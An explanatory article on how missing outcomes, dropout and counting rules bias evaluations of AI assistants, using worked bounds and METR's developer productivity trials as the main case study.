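# Missing outcomes and counting rules in studies of AI assistants in use

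## How outcomes go missing and what rules fill the gap

Field studies of AI assistants look at people who use the tools in their ordinary work, study or medical care, and usually compare them with people who don't. To judge whether a tool helped, an evaluator needs an outcome for each person or task, such as whether the refund arrived, the software bug was fixed or the patient recovered. Often that outcome isn't recorded. A customer asks a chatbot about a refund, reads the reply and closes the window, and the company's log ends there. A programmer starts a task with an AI coding tool, moves on to other work, and never marks the task as finished or abandoned. A medical chatbot advises a patient to see a doctor within the week, and the patient never answers the researchers' follow-up messages.

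The evaluator still has to report a number, and so needs a counting rule, a convention for scoring a case whose outcome is unknown or whose end is undefined. The usual rules are to drop the case, count it as a failure, count it as a success, or stop counting on a fixed day and record each case as it stands then. When between a tenth and a fifth of the outcomes are missing, the choice of rule can turn a benefit of 15 percentage points into one of 6, and the data may not rule out harm.

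### Unrecorded, not yet, or undefined

Each of these cases appears in a spreadsheet as an empty cell, but the cells are empty for different reasons. The patient either recovered or did not, so her outcome exists, and researchers could still learn it from a phone call or a hospital record. Her case is an example of attrition, the loss of participants or tasks from a study before anyone has measured their outcome.

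If a task is still open when the evaluator counts, the event of interest may yet happen. This is called right-censoring, which means knowing only that an event had not happened by the time observation stopped. It is routine in medicine. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a guideline on reporting randomised trials, notes that many trials end everyone's follow-up on one calendar date. People who joined late are therefore observed for less time. Readers often cannot tell how much less. In one review of oncology papers that the CONSORT text cites, only 32 of 132 gave the date on which follow-up ended. One remedy is to count only events that occur within a fixed follow-up window, say 30 days from each person's start. Another is to use survival methods, which account for how long each case was observed. The programmer's Monday task is awkward because it may be still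 in progress or abandoned, and waiting longer would help only in the first case.

Some outcomes do not exist, so no follow-up can recover them. *The Truncation-by-Death Problem* (McConnell, Stuart and Devaney, 2008) gives the example of programmes meant to improve marriages, where the quality of the relationship is undefined once a couple has split up. In AI studies, this usually happens when nobody attempted a task. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that participants in the AI condition skipped 6% of test questions on average, against 1% for controls. A skipped question has no right or wrong answer to record. Dropping the skips measures how good people's answers are when they give one, while marking them as misses measures how many problems people solve. Either measure can be reasonable, but in a study of persistence, dropping the skips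 would discard part of the finding.

So the right rule depends on the question. A fully specified question is called an estimand, the exact quantity a study is designed to estimate, including how it treats dropout and non-use.

### Why random assignment does not protect a comparison of those who remain

Many studies assign the AI tool at random. This makes the two groups alike on average, in both measured and unmeasured traits, so any later difference between them must come from the tool or from chance. Randomisation guarantees this similarity only for the full groups, so an intention-to-treat analysis compares everyone as assigned, whether or not they used the tool. This requires everyone's outcome. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* points out that a trial that leaves out any randomised participant no longer has an intention-to-treat analysis in the strict sense.

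The group still present at the end formed after the lottery, and the tool may have affected who is in it. Suppose an AI tool has no effect, so 60 of 100 users succeed with it and 60 of 100 succeed without it. In the AI group, 20 users who are failing quit the study in annoyance. In the other group, 20 users who have already succeeded skip the final survey because they see no reason to fill it in. The evaluator then observes 60 successes among 80 people with AI (75%) and 40 among 80 without it (50%), so a tool with no effect appears to raise the success rate by 25 percentage points.

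Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) write in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes* that missing outcomes "in effect undo the random assignment". Bell, Kenward and colleagues (2013) warn in *Differential dropout and bias in randomised controlled trials* that equal dropout can bias a result and unequal dropout need not. Evaluators often offer equal rates as reassurance, but the rates in the invented case are identical. By contrast, if a faulty mail server randomly loses 30 replies from one group and 10 from the other, the study has less data but no bias.

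Differential attrition, meaning attrition at different rates or for different reasons in the groups under comparison, is a warning sign because something caused the difference. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for fourteen days or, in the control group, for one day. They chose a one-day control partly to keep dropout even, but 85.9% of the fourteen-day group completed the survey at the end of the intervention, against 74.3% of the control group. Payment may partly explain the gap, since full compliance earned $80 in the fourteen-day group and $5.71 in the control group.

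The headline finding is a modest fall in loneliness among those who gave up AI. How dropout biases this finding depends on which controls left. If the loneliest left, the remaining controls look less lonely than the full group would have, and the study understates the benefit of giving up AI. If busy, sociable people left, the study overstates it. The completion rates don't show which happened.

### Three assumptions about the people who left

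An evaluator has to assume something about the missing outcomes to get a single number. Statisticians group these assumptions under three names that are often confused. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) explain the differences in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, using blood pressure in medical records as an example.

Readings are *missing completely at random* if the patients without one are a random subset of all patients, as they would be if a computer fault wiped every tenth record. The observed cases then represent the rest, and ignoring the gaps only reduces the sample size.

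*Missing at random* is a weaker assumption than *missing completely at random*. It allows missing values to differ systematically from observed ones, as long as other recorded traits explain the whole difference. In Bhaskaran and Smeeth's simulated records, 80% of young patients without heart disease have no blood pressure reading, and their average pressure is 110. Among elderly patients with heart disease, only 10% lack a reading, and the average is 135. A plain average of the recorded readings is therefore too high. But within each combination of age and disease, patients with and without a reading have similar pressures. An analyst can therefore get the right overall average by averaging the readings within each group and weighting each result by the number of patients in the group, including those without a reading.

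That repair fails when data are *missing not at random*, meaning that even among people who match on everything recorded, the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself. Bhaskaran and Smeeth give the example of body weight, where a doctor who sees that a patient is overweight is more likely to weigh them. For an AI tutor, suppose that pupils with poor earlier grades leave more often. If those who leave would have scored like the pupils with equally poor grades who stay, the scores are missing at random given earlier grades. If pupils leave because the tutor's explanations confuse them, and no recorded trait captures that confusion, the scores are missing not at random. When the gap arises because observation stops early, the corresponding term is informative censoring, which means that the early stop is related to the outcome the evaluator would have seen, so the remaining cases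 are misleading.

Most real studies probably have both kinds of missing outcome. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2026) describes a drug trial in which some patients drop out because they move house and others because of side effects that are also related to the outcome, and the researcher cannot tell which patients left for which reason. In a chatbot study, one person could easily drop out because they forgot their password and another because the chatbot gave them bad advice.

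No test on the data can show that outcomes are missing at random, because the test would require the missing values. Dropping the incomplete cases does not avoid this problem. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which advises on trial protocols, lists complete-case analysis (analyzing only the cases with a recorded outcome) among the methods that typically rest on unverifiable assumptions.

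That rule is still common. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lost 28 of its 183 participants and analysed the 155 who finished. Its reported percentages imply that about 12 of the 28 were in the chatbot group and 16 in the control group. The researchers committed to this rule before the study began, so they did not pick it for its result. The assumption behind it could still be false, because someone who gives up on a companion chatbot after a week may well have had a worse time with it than someone who stays for three.

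Zhao and colleagues took a more careful approach. They fitted a statistical model that uses whatever answers each person gave, including those of people who later left, and that is valid if the remaining answers are missing at random. This means assuming that, among people with the same recorded traits and earlier answers, leavers ended up no more or less lonely than stayers. Having several rounds of earlier loneliness scores makes this assumption more plausible. As a check, they reweighted the final survey so that people who resembled the leavers counted for more, and got similar estimates. This gives some reassurance about the choice of model but less about the missing people, because reweighting normally relies on a similar assumption. As Coppock and colleagues note, it presupposes that the gaps do not depend on the unseen outcomes once the recorded traits are taken into account.

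Imputation fills in a missing outcome with an assumed or predicted value. A crude form scores every user who doesn't respond as a failure. A more refined form, multiple imputation, repeats a prediction many times so that the result reflects the prediction's uncertainty. Another simple form carries a person's last recorded value forward to the end of the study. According to the CONSORT text, this method has been severely criticized because the assumption behind it rarely holds. In a study of an AI assistant, a user's high rating just before she quit is weak evidence of how she felt a month later.

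### Saying in advance what happens when people stop

Drug regulators have worked on the problem of missing outcomes for longer than anyone in AI evaluation. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which works with regulators and the pharmaceutical industry on common standards for drug development, finalised E9(R1), an addendum to its statistical guideline, in November 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the American edition, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, in 2021. This guidance is not binding, even on drug companies, and its logic applies fairly easily to software.

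Under the guideline, researchers first state the trial's estimand, then choose a method of analysis to match, then plan a sensitivity analysis, which varies the method's assumptions to see whether the result holds. The estimand has to specify the treatments, the population, the outcome variable and the summary that compares the groups. It also has to account for *intercurrent events*, which occur after treatment starts and either change what a later measurement means or make it impossible. Stopping the treatment is the standard example.

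The guideline strictly separates stopping treatment from leaving the study, and the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues contains both. Of the 306 people asked to go without AI for fourteen days, 43 did not complete the final survey, so their outcomes are missing data. Another 49 completed it but had used AI during the period, according to their own reports or monitoring software. Their loneliness scores are available, but how to analyze them is an open question.

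The guideline's five strategies apply as follows to a pupil who stops using an AI tutor in week three of a ten-week course.

| Strategy | What the evaluator does with the pupil | What the result describes |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Uses her final exam score as it is | The effect of offering the tutor |
| Hypothetical | Estimates the score she would have had if she had carried on | The effect in a world where such pupils do not stop |
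| Composite | Counts stopping as a failure, whatever her score | The effect on carrying on and passing, taken together |
| While on treatment | Uses her results up to week three | The effect during use |
| Principal stratum | Restricts the question to pupils who would carry on if given the tutor | The effect on persistent users |

Treatment policy is the closest to intention to treat, but it works only if the evaluator keeps measuring people after they stop. An AI company that cannot measure users after they close their accounts would have to guess their outcomes. The composite strategy avoids guessing, but the guideline asks that a score for failure reflect a real lack of benefit. It plausibly does when patients give up a drug because of side effects, but people sometimes stop using a chatbot because it answered their question. The principal-stratum strategy is the easiest to get wrong,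 since it concerns pupils who *would* persist if given the tutor, and nobody can identify them in the comparison group. Comparing pupils who kept using the AI tutor with comparison pupils who completed their own course generally means comparing different kinds of people.

Under the guideline, a protocol should name the primary estimand, the main method and the sensitivity analysis before the trial starts. The final report should give the number and timing of intercurrent events in each group. Changing the estimand midway should normally require a formal amendment. The FDA text also recommends a plan for recording *why* data are missing, since someone recorded as "lost to follow-up" may have given up because the treatment was not working.

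Parts of the ICH guideline remain unsettled after several years of use. In December 2025 a working group of practitioners asked the ICH to clarify a list of points in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, 2025), and two of them matter for AI studies. Intercurrent events are defined as occurring after treatment begins, so it is unclear how to classify a person who receives access to a tool and never opens it. Practitioners also disagree about what it means for a measurement not to exist. A dead patient's blood pressure plainly does not exist. Some would say the same of a measurement from a blood sample that the laboratory ruined, but Fletcher and colleagues want the guideline to treat such failures as missing data, separate from outcomes that cannot exist.

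### One trial, five answers

In an invented trial, 100 users work with an AI assistant and 100 work without one. The outcome is whether a user completes the task. The evaluator observes this outcome for 80 users in the AI group, of whom 60 succeed, and for 90 in the comparison group, of whom 54 succeed. The outcomes of the other 20 users in the AI group and 10 in the comparison group are unknown.

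| Counting rule | With AI | Without AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the missing | 60 of 80 = 75% | 54 of 90 = 60% | +15 |
| Score the missing as failures | 60 of 100 = 60% | 54 of 100 = 54% | +6 |
| Score the missing as successes | 80 of 100 = 80% | 64 of 100 = 64% | +16 |
| Least favourable to AI | 60 of 100 = 60% | 64 of 100 = 64% | −4 |
| Most favourable to AI | 80 of 100 = 80% | 54 of 100 = 54% | +26 |

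The last two rows show the worst-case bounds, which are the lowest and highest effects the missing outcomes could produce. The lower bound is the effect if all 20 missing AI users failed and all 10 missing comparison users succeeded. The upper bound is the effect if the reverse happened.

It helps to see every row as a guess about the same two unknowns. Let *a* be the share of the missing AI users who in fact succeeded, and *b* the share of the missing comparison users who did. The true difference in points is then

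6 + 20*a* − 10*b*.

Scoring everyone missing as a failure sets both *a* and *b* to zero. Dropping the missing users also assumes outcomes for them if the result is used as an estimate for all 200 users. It sets *a* to 75% and *b* to 60%, the rates among the observed users, and 6 + 15 − 6 gives the +15. Any rule that assigns the missing users in both groups the same success rate gives a difference between +6 and +16. The failure rule gives the lowest value because the AI group has twice as many missing users to count as failures.

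The assistant could have done harm only if more than 60% of the missing comparison users succeeded and fewer than 20% of the missing AI users did. Searching for such break-even values is called a tipping-point analysis. Whether so large a gap is plausible depends on why people left. It would be far-fetched if both groups dropped out because the surveys bored them, but less so if the AI users left in frustration and the comparison users left because they had finished.

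Giving missing outcomes the same value in both groups is therefore still an assumption, even when that value is extreme. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), which compares AI facilitators for group tasks across two studies, set every missing rating in both studies to the top of the scale (the third row of the table). It chose this value because, of the options that treat both groups alike, it was the most favourable to the newer system. The newer facilitator still scored lower on perceived productivity, at 3.99 against 4.15 on a five-point scale. True worst-case bounds would have been wider, but the difference probably matters little here because very few ratings were missing among the participants analysed.

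### The general formula

The same steps work for any yes/no outcome. Write *m*₁ for the share of outcomes missing in the AI group and *p*₁ for the success rate among its observed members, with *m*₀ and *p*₀ for the comparison group. The success rate of the whole AI group is

(1 − *m*₁)*p*₁ + *m*₁*a*,

where *a* can be anything from 0 to 1. The rate is therefore at least (1 − *m*₁)*p*₁ and at most (1 − *m*₁)*p*₁ + *m*₁. The comparison group works the same way. Subtracting the highest comparison rate from the lowest AI rate gives the lower bound on the effect, and subtracting the lowest comparison rate from the highest AI rate gives the upper:

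lower bound = (1 − *m*₁)*p*₁ − (1 − *m*₀)*p*₀ − *m*₀

upper bound = (1 − *m*₁)*p*₁ + *m*₁ − (1 − *m*₀)*p*₀

In the invented trial these are 0.60 − 0.54 − 0.10 = −0.04 and 0.60 + 0.20 − 0.54 = +0.26. Subtract one bound from the other and the success rates cancel:

width = *m*₁ + *m*₀.

The width of the worst-case bounds is the sum of the two missing shares, here 20% plus 10%, or 30 points. It would be the same with a million users if the same shares were missing. Coppock and colleagues show that, for any outcome with a minimum and a maximum, the width is that sum multiplied by the distance between the two. They note that the bounds can't be narrowed without further assumptions. An outcome with no maximum, such as the hours a task takes, has no finite worst case unless someone imposes a maximum.

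In the deactivation trial, 14.1% and 25.7% of the final surveys were missing in the two groups, so the bounds for any yes/no question on that survey would be about 40 points wide. For the companion chatbot trial, the width is roughly 30 points. The four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) lost only 3.5% to 5.0% of participants after the conversations began, so their bounds would be roughly 7 to 10 points wide. Attrition still differed between groups in two of the four, and the paper checks its result with trimming bounds (Lee 2008), which give a narrower range by removing the surplus of observed cases from the group with less attrition. AI was still more persuasive than the human persuaders under this check.

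Worst-case bounds are often too wide to be useful, but evaluators can narrow them with assumptions or more data. Rubinstein and colleagues work through a hypothetical treatment that raises the risk of a bad outcome by 17 percentage points, with about 21% of outcomes missing. Analysing only the observed cases gives an increase of 13.5 points, and the worst-case bounds run from −7 to +35. The evaluator might assume that people who drop out for reasons related to the outcome are at no lower risk than those who stay, and that they make up at most 80% of those with missing outcomes. Under both assumptions, the range shrinks to between 3 and 29 points, which is entirely above zero.

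An evaluator can narrow the bounds by collecting outcomes from a random sample of the people who disappeared, which Coppock and colleagues call double sampling. In the invented trial, suppose she randomly picks 10 of the 20 missing AI users and 5 of the 10 missing comparison users, and telephones them persistently. She reaches 8 and 4, and half of each succeeded. Between 4 and 6 of the 10 AI users she picked therefore succeeded, which puts the success rate for the whole AI group between 68% and 72%. The same calculation puts the comparison group between 58% and 60%. The bounds on the difference between the groups shrink from 30 points wide to 6, running from +8 to +14. With only 12 people reached, the sampling error on those figures would be large, and a real study would need many more. People would also have to give the same answers by telephone as they would have given in the original survey,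 which is doubtful if months have passed or if the evaluator paid them to pick up.

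## Two trials of software developers who chose which tasks to submit

In the invented trial of 200 users, the evaluator knew how many outcomes were missing, but she would not have known this if the users had chosen which tasks to show her. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in two randomised trials of AI coding tools. In the early-2025 trial, programmers took 19% longer over tasks when they could use AI. In a trial that began in August 2025, programmers took less time with AI, but many of them held back tasks that they might have had to do without it. METR now thinks the later estimate is probably a poor guide to how much AI helps.

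### How the early-2025 trial counted a finished task

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, studied 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined for each task whether the developer could use AI.

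The trial compares tasks on which AI was allowed with tasks on which it was not, and most developers worked under both conditions. Developers could choose not to use AI when it was allowed, and in the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, they used no chatbots or coding agents on 16% of AI-allowed tasks. The 19% increase in completion time is therefore the effect of permission to use AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

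A task normally ended with a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. Another developer usually reviewed it, and the author made any corrections and merged it into the project. Developers reported the time they spent actively working before and after the review, which included making corrections but not waiting for a reviewer.

This gave most tasks a clear end, but 27 had not gone through review when the study closed. For these, Becker and colleagues filled in the average post-review time for the same condition, which was 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 minutes without. They also tested two deliberately unequal imputations, each adding an hour to the unreviewed tasks in one condition and nothing to those in the other. The estimated slowdown was 14% in one case and 23% in the other. The choice of rule matters little here because it fills in only the last part of a task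 that takes two hours on average.

Unfinished tasks are a bigger problem because the trial has no completion times for them. The developers had promised to complete everything after they learned the assignments, but they left 7 AI-disallowed and 6 AI-allowed tasks undone. They deliberately dropped another 24, 11 of them because they proved too hard. The main result is a complete-case analysis of the 246 finished tasks, which leaves out roughly 13% of the total.

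The 11 hard tasks would presumably have taken a long time. If most of them were AI-disallowed, dropping them lowered the average time for AI-disallowed tasks, and the trial exaggerates the slowdown. Becker and colleagues asked the developers about the dropped tasks, reviewed them by hand, and found no sign that developers dropped them because of the assignment. The slowdown was 21% among developers who had no accidental dropout and 42% among those who had completed all their AI-disallowed tasks, so a few people can change the estimate a lot in a trial of 16.

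### Developers who would not work without AI

METR started the second trial with a larger pool of developers and newer tools, and cut the pay to $50 an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the data give an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI.

The trial had 57 developers, and METR (2026) has data on more than 800 of their tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the early-2025 trial. As in that trial, all the developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it.

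| Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time with AI. Both late-2025 intervals include zero, so neither group's result alone rules out that AI made no difference. Six of the original 16 developers did not return, so the change from +19% to −18% does not compare the same group over time.

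METR does not report how many developers refused to join. It infers that the trial is missing the developers most optimistic about AI. If they save more time with AI than those who joined, the trial understates the average time saved among open-source developers.

That direction is more likely, but expectations are weak evidence of time saved. In the early-2025 trial, AI slowed developers down on average, yet 69% kept using Cursor, the AI code editor METR had supplied, after the study ended. Some said working with AI took less effort. A developer may likewise turn down a trial because working by hand has become unpleasant, even if they are not much faster with AI than the people who accept.

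### Tasks that developers held back

Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that they estimated would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand, which would be a time saving of 90%.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three. The developer submits the seven and withholds the three, so the trial measures a saving of 10%. The average over all ten is

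(7 × 10% + 3 × 70%) ÷ 10 = 28%.

Random assignment can't correct for the three tasks the developer didn't submit, because the coin flip applies only to the other seven. It gives a fair comparison of those seven with and without AI, and 10% is the right answer for them. Submitting a thousand tasks chosen in the same way would make the 10% estimate more precise, but it would still leave out the kinds of tasks the developer holds back.

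Even with full data on all ten tasks, the evaluator would have to choose how to average them. METR's early-2025 analysis used the logarithm of completion time, which in effect averages proportional changes. A task that falls to 30% of its former time then affects the result more than it would in a plain average of percentages. The evaluator could also add up the hours, which gives long tasks more weight. The last row of this table assumes that the withheld tasks take ten hours each without AI and the submitted ones two.

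| How the evaluator averages | Seven submitted tasks | All ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage saved, each task counting equally | 10% | 28% |
| Logarithms of the times | 10% | 35% |
| Total hours saved, with longer withheld tasks | 10% | 51% |

The three methods give the same result for the submitted tasks only because AI saves 10% on each one. When the withheld tasks are included, the choice of estimand affects the result almost as much as the selection did.

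For the plain average, write *w* for the share of tasks withheld, *s* for the saving on submitted tasks and *u* for the saving on withheld ones. The overall saving is

(1 − *w*)*s* + *wu*.

METR has an estimate of *s* but knows neither *w* nor *u*. The figure of 30% to 50% is a share of developers, so it can't be used as *w*. It counts a developer who withheld one task in twenty the same as one who withheld half. METR says only that the selection seems to affect a minority of tasks.

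The formula still limits how much the missing tasks could raise the overall saving. New developers saved 4% on the tasks they submitted. If they withheld 30% of their tasks, and AI could have done all of those instantly, their overall saving would be 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 100, or about 33%. The formula doesn't limit how much the missing tasks could lower the saving, because a task could take several times as long with AI.

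### Tasks abandoned after the coin flip

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI. One finished none of their AI-disallowed tasks. Losing these tasks damages the comparison more than developers not submitting tasks in the first place, because it makes the AI-allowed and AI-disallowed groups different.

Suppose a trial has ten tasks in each condition, of which eight would take 2 hours by hand and two would take 10 hours, and AI cuts the time for every task by a quarter. The true averages are 3.6 hours without AI and 2.7 with it. If developers give up on the two long tasks when they can't use AI, the average without AI falls to 2 hours, and AI appears to make tasks take 35% longer.

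Adjusting for the developers' forecasts would reveal the problem in this case. Developers would have predicted about 10 hours for the long tasks, so the evaluator could compare tasks with similar forecasts and would see that no long AI-disallowed tasks were left. In the terms of the first section, the times would be missing at random given the forecast, at least among the short tasks. The adjustment fails for tasks that turned out harder than their developers had predicted. If developers abandon those tasks more readily when they can't use AI, the trial understates AI's benefit.

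The developer who finished no AI-disallowed tasks still has AI-allowed times in the data, but no AI-disallowed times to compare them with. This biases the result in an unknown direction, making AI look slower than it is if the developer tends to overrun forecasts and faster if they tend to beat them.

An evaluator could treat an abandoned task as right-censored at the hours already spent on it, but this doesn't help with a task the developer never opened.

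### Hours that belong to two tasks

Coding agents can work for long stretches without a person, which created a separate problem in measuring time. Developers told METR they often did unrelated work while an agent was running, and then found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken.

Suppose a developer runs agents on two tasks side by side and finishes both in 3 hours. By hand, each would have taken 2.5 hours, or 5 in all, so AI saved 40% of the time. If the developer records 3 hours against each task, the log totals 6 hours, and AI appears to have made the work take 20% longer. But a developer who records only the minutes spent typing instructions, and forgets the time spent switching between tasks and checking results, makes the work with AI look faster than it was.

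The early-2025 instruction to report only active time would settle some of these cases. The instruction mattered less then, because developers spent only about 4% of their time waiting for AI output in the AI-allowed tasks that the researchers labelled. When people run several agents at once, the rule for dividing up an hour can determine whether the result shows time saved or time lost. It isn't known which error was more common in the late-2025 trial, so this problem doesn't firmly support the idea that the trial understates the saving. METR judged it less severe than the refusals and the withheld tasks.

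### Is the estimate a lower bound?

METR concludes that refusals and withheld tasks together probably make its estimate a lower bound on AI's true effect for these developers. This holds only if *u*, the saving from AI on withheld tasks, is larger than *s*, the saving on submitted tasks, and nobody has measured *u*.

The best evidence for the claim comes from the early-2025 trial, where developers forecast the time AI would save on every task before the coin flip. They were badly wrong about the average, but they could tell which tasks suited AI. The slowdown shrank steadily as the forecast saving rose, and AI did not slow developers down on the tasks with the largest forecast savings. Developers who hold back the tasks they expect AI to do best are therefore probably holding back tasks where it does better than average. But the benefit on those tasks may be small. Developers had predicted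 savings of at least a third on the most promising tasks, and the trial found no slowdown on them, which is far from the 70% in the invented example.

A tipping-point calculation supports the same conclusion. If AI saved 4% of the time on submitted tasks and developers withheld 30% of tasks, AI would have to make the withheld tasks take about 9% longer to cancel the overall saving. Such a slowdown was conceivable with the tools of early 2025, but it is hard to believe with late-2025 agents on tasks that developers withheld because AI is good at them.

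"Lower bound" is still a loose term here, because it describes the direction of one kind of bias and doesn't account for chance. The data are compatible with a true effect on the new developers' submitted tasks anywhere from a 15% saving to a 9% slowdown, so the 4% estimate is not the minimum that AI could be saving.

METR attributes most of the increase in selection to developers' higher hopes of AI, but thinks that the pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed. For people already in the trial, the cut probably strengthened the bias that METR describes, since $50 is less compensation for an hour of tedious work without AI. Its effect on who joined is harder to guess. Lower pay may have put off busy professionals, who might gain either more or less from AI than the people who stayed. The new recruits also worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where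 the early-2025 paper suggested that AI might help more. Their estimated time saving was smaller than that of the returning developers, but the intervals overlap so much that the gap may be chance. Because METR changed the pay, the participants and the tools together, their effects can't be separated in the data.

Differences in quality could bias the estimated benefit of AI in either direction. Some developers said that the finished code, or the amount of testing and documentation, differed between conditions. If they used AI to write tests that they would otherwise have skipped, the recorded times understate the benefit. If they accepted worse code, someone will have to spend part of the saved time dealing with it later. The early-2025 trial may have had the same problem. AI-allowed tasks had 47% more lines of code per forecast hour, but that difference could have been due to chance, and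 longer code isn't necessarily better.

### When AI changes which tasks are worth doing

Some developers also told METR that they now attempted different types of tasks that suited agents. This affects what the trial should measure. In a May 2026 note, METR (2026) distinguishes three versions of *uplift*, its word for the effect of AI on productivity. Uplift on old tasks covers the work people would do in a typical day before AI was available. Uplift on new tasks covers the work they do once they have AI. Uplift in value is how much more useful work they produce, and it lies between the other two.

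The ordering follows from people choosing their tasks sensibly. Someone with AI could do the old mix of tasks faster, and will switch to a new mix only if it is worth at least as much, so the gain in value is at least as large as the uplift on the old tasks. Someone without AI would choose work better suited to working unaided rather than do the new mix by hand, so they would lose less value than the time saved on the new tasks implies.

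A measured speedup can be much larger than the gain in value. METR (2026), in a report on a survey of technical workers, gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. The whole week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so the speedup is 3.9 times. But without AI the academic would not have built the website, and may have lost little by not having it. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such tasks "Cadillac tasks".

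Some of the withheld tasks may be low-value work that developers took on because AI made it quick. If the three withheld tasks in the invented example are websites that nobody much needed, 28% is still the correct time saving over all ten tasks, but it overstates what the developer gained. METR's claim that its estimate is a lower bound is therefore better supported for time saved on the work developers now do than for the value of that work. METR thinks the tasks in both trials plausibly fall between the mix developers worked on before AI and the mix they work on now, which makes either estimate hard to translate into value. The problem was probably small in the early-2025 trial, since developers didn't seem to change their tasks in response to AI.

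### An outside reanalysis

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of data METR released, examined how much the time saving from AI varies. It found a saving of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. In a model that lets the effect differ between developers, the largest estimated saving for any one developer was 25%.

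The tasks that developers would be most tempted to withhold had the larger saving, 12% compared with 5%, which fits METR's account. The evidence is modest because TFD tried several cut-offs and favoured those that gave a bigger difference, and the analysis reports no confidence intervals.

TFD then roughly adjusted for missing tasks and developers. It assumed that half of each were missing, that the missing tasks resembled those with high forecast savings, and that the missing developers resembled the one with the 25% saving. This gives an overall saving of about 20%. TFD chose inputs that favour a high figure and does not offer it as a best guess.

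20% isn't a safe upper limit either. The calculation fills in the missing tasks with values from tasks in the data, but the true values for the tasks that developers withheld may fall outside that range. In the invented example, the seven submitted tasks all show a saving of 10%, so no reanalysis of them could reveal that the other three save 70%.

### Designs that would lose less

One of the six ways forward METR lists is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly at higher pay. This would directly address refusals and unfinished tasks, because a week without AI is easier to accept than several months. It is unclear how much METR would have to pay the most committed AI users, who are the people it most wants to learn about.

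Another option is to randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks to avoid doing them without AI. But METR expects more developers to refuse to take part, since half of the participants would have to give up AI completely. The design also needs more people to detect the same effect.

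Three of the proposals don't require anyone to work without AI. METR could observe how developers use AI, for instance from public code or logs of agents' work, but people choose when to use AI, so the comparison would no longer be random. It could test agents working alone, which would show what the agents can do but not how much they help a person. Or it could rely on questionnaires, which also have limits. In METR's survey, the 349 respondents reported a median change in speed of 3 times and a change in the value of their work of between 1.4 and 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so this evidence also has a selection problem, and METR suspects that the answers are too high.

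A threefold speed-up means 67% less time. Under the plain average used above, a 4% saving on submitted tasks could rise to 67% across all tasks only if developers had withheld about two thirds of their tasks and AI did all of those instantly. The share withheld could be smaller if those tasks were longer than the submitted ones, and the survey covered different people at a later date. Even so, withheld tasks alone are unlikely to explain the difference between the two figures.

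The remaining proposal is to give every developer the same fixed task, so that no one can withhold tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out that assigned tasks are less realistic and do not show whether developers get more of their own work done. Studies that let developers bring their own work are more realistic but tend to be small, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a rollout at Microsoft.

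METR could also keep its original design but ask developers to list every task they plan to do, with forecasts, including those they don't want to submit. METR would then know *w*. It could pick some withheld tasks at random and offer developers much higher pay to put them through the coin flip. This would apply double sampling to tasks. Developers might still leave tasks off the list, and the higher pay might change how they work, but even a few dozen such tasks would give a first estimate of *u*.

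### What METR measured later in 2026

In November METR tried out the fixed-task design, as reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). METR randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a program for training AI models run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

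This design avoids several of the earlier losses. Every participant has AI and is assigned the task. The task also doesn't need a natural end, because the researchers can measure how fast the program runs at any point in the eight hours. But the pilot only compares a newer model with an older one on a single task, so it can't show how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. These estimates describe a whole company's progress, with no randomised comparison group,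 so they can't replace the missing estimate of time saved per task.

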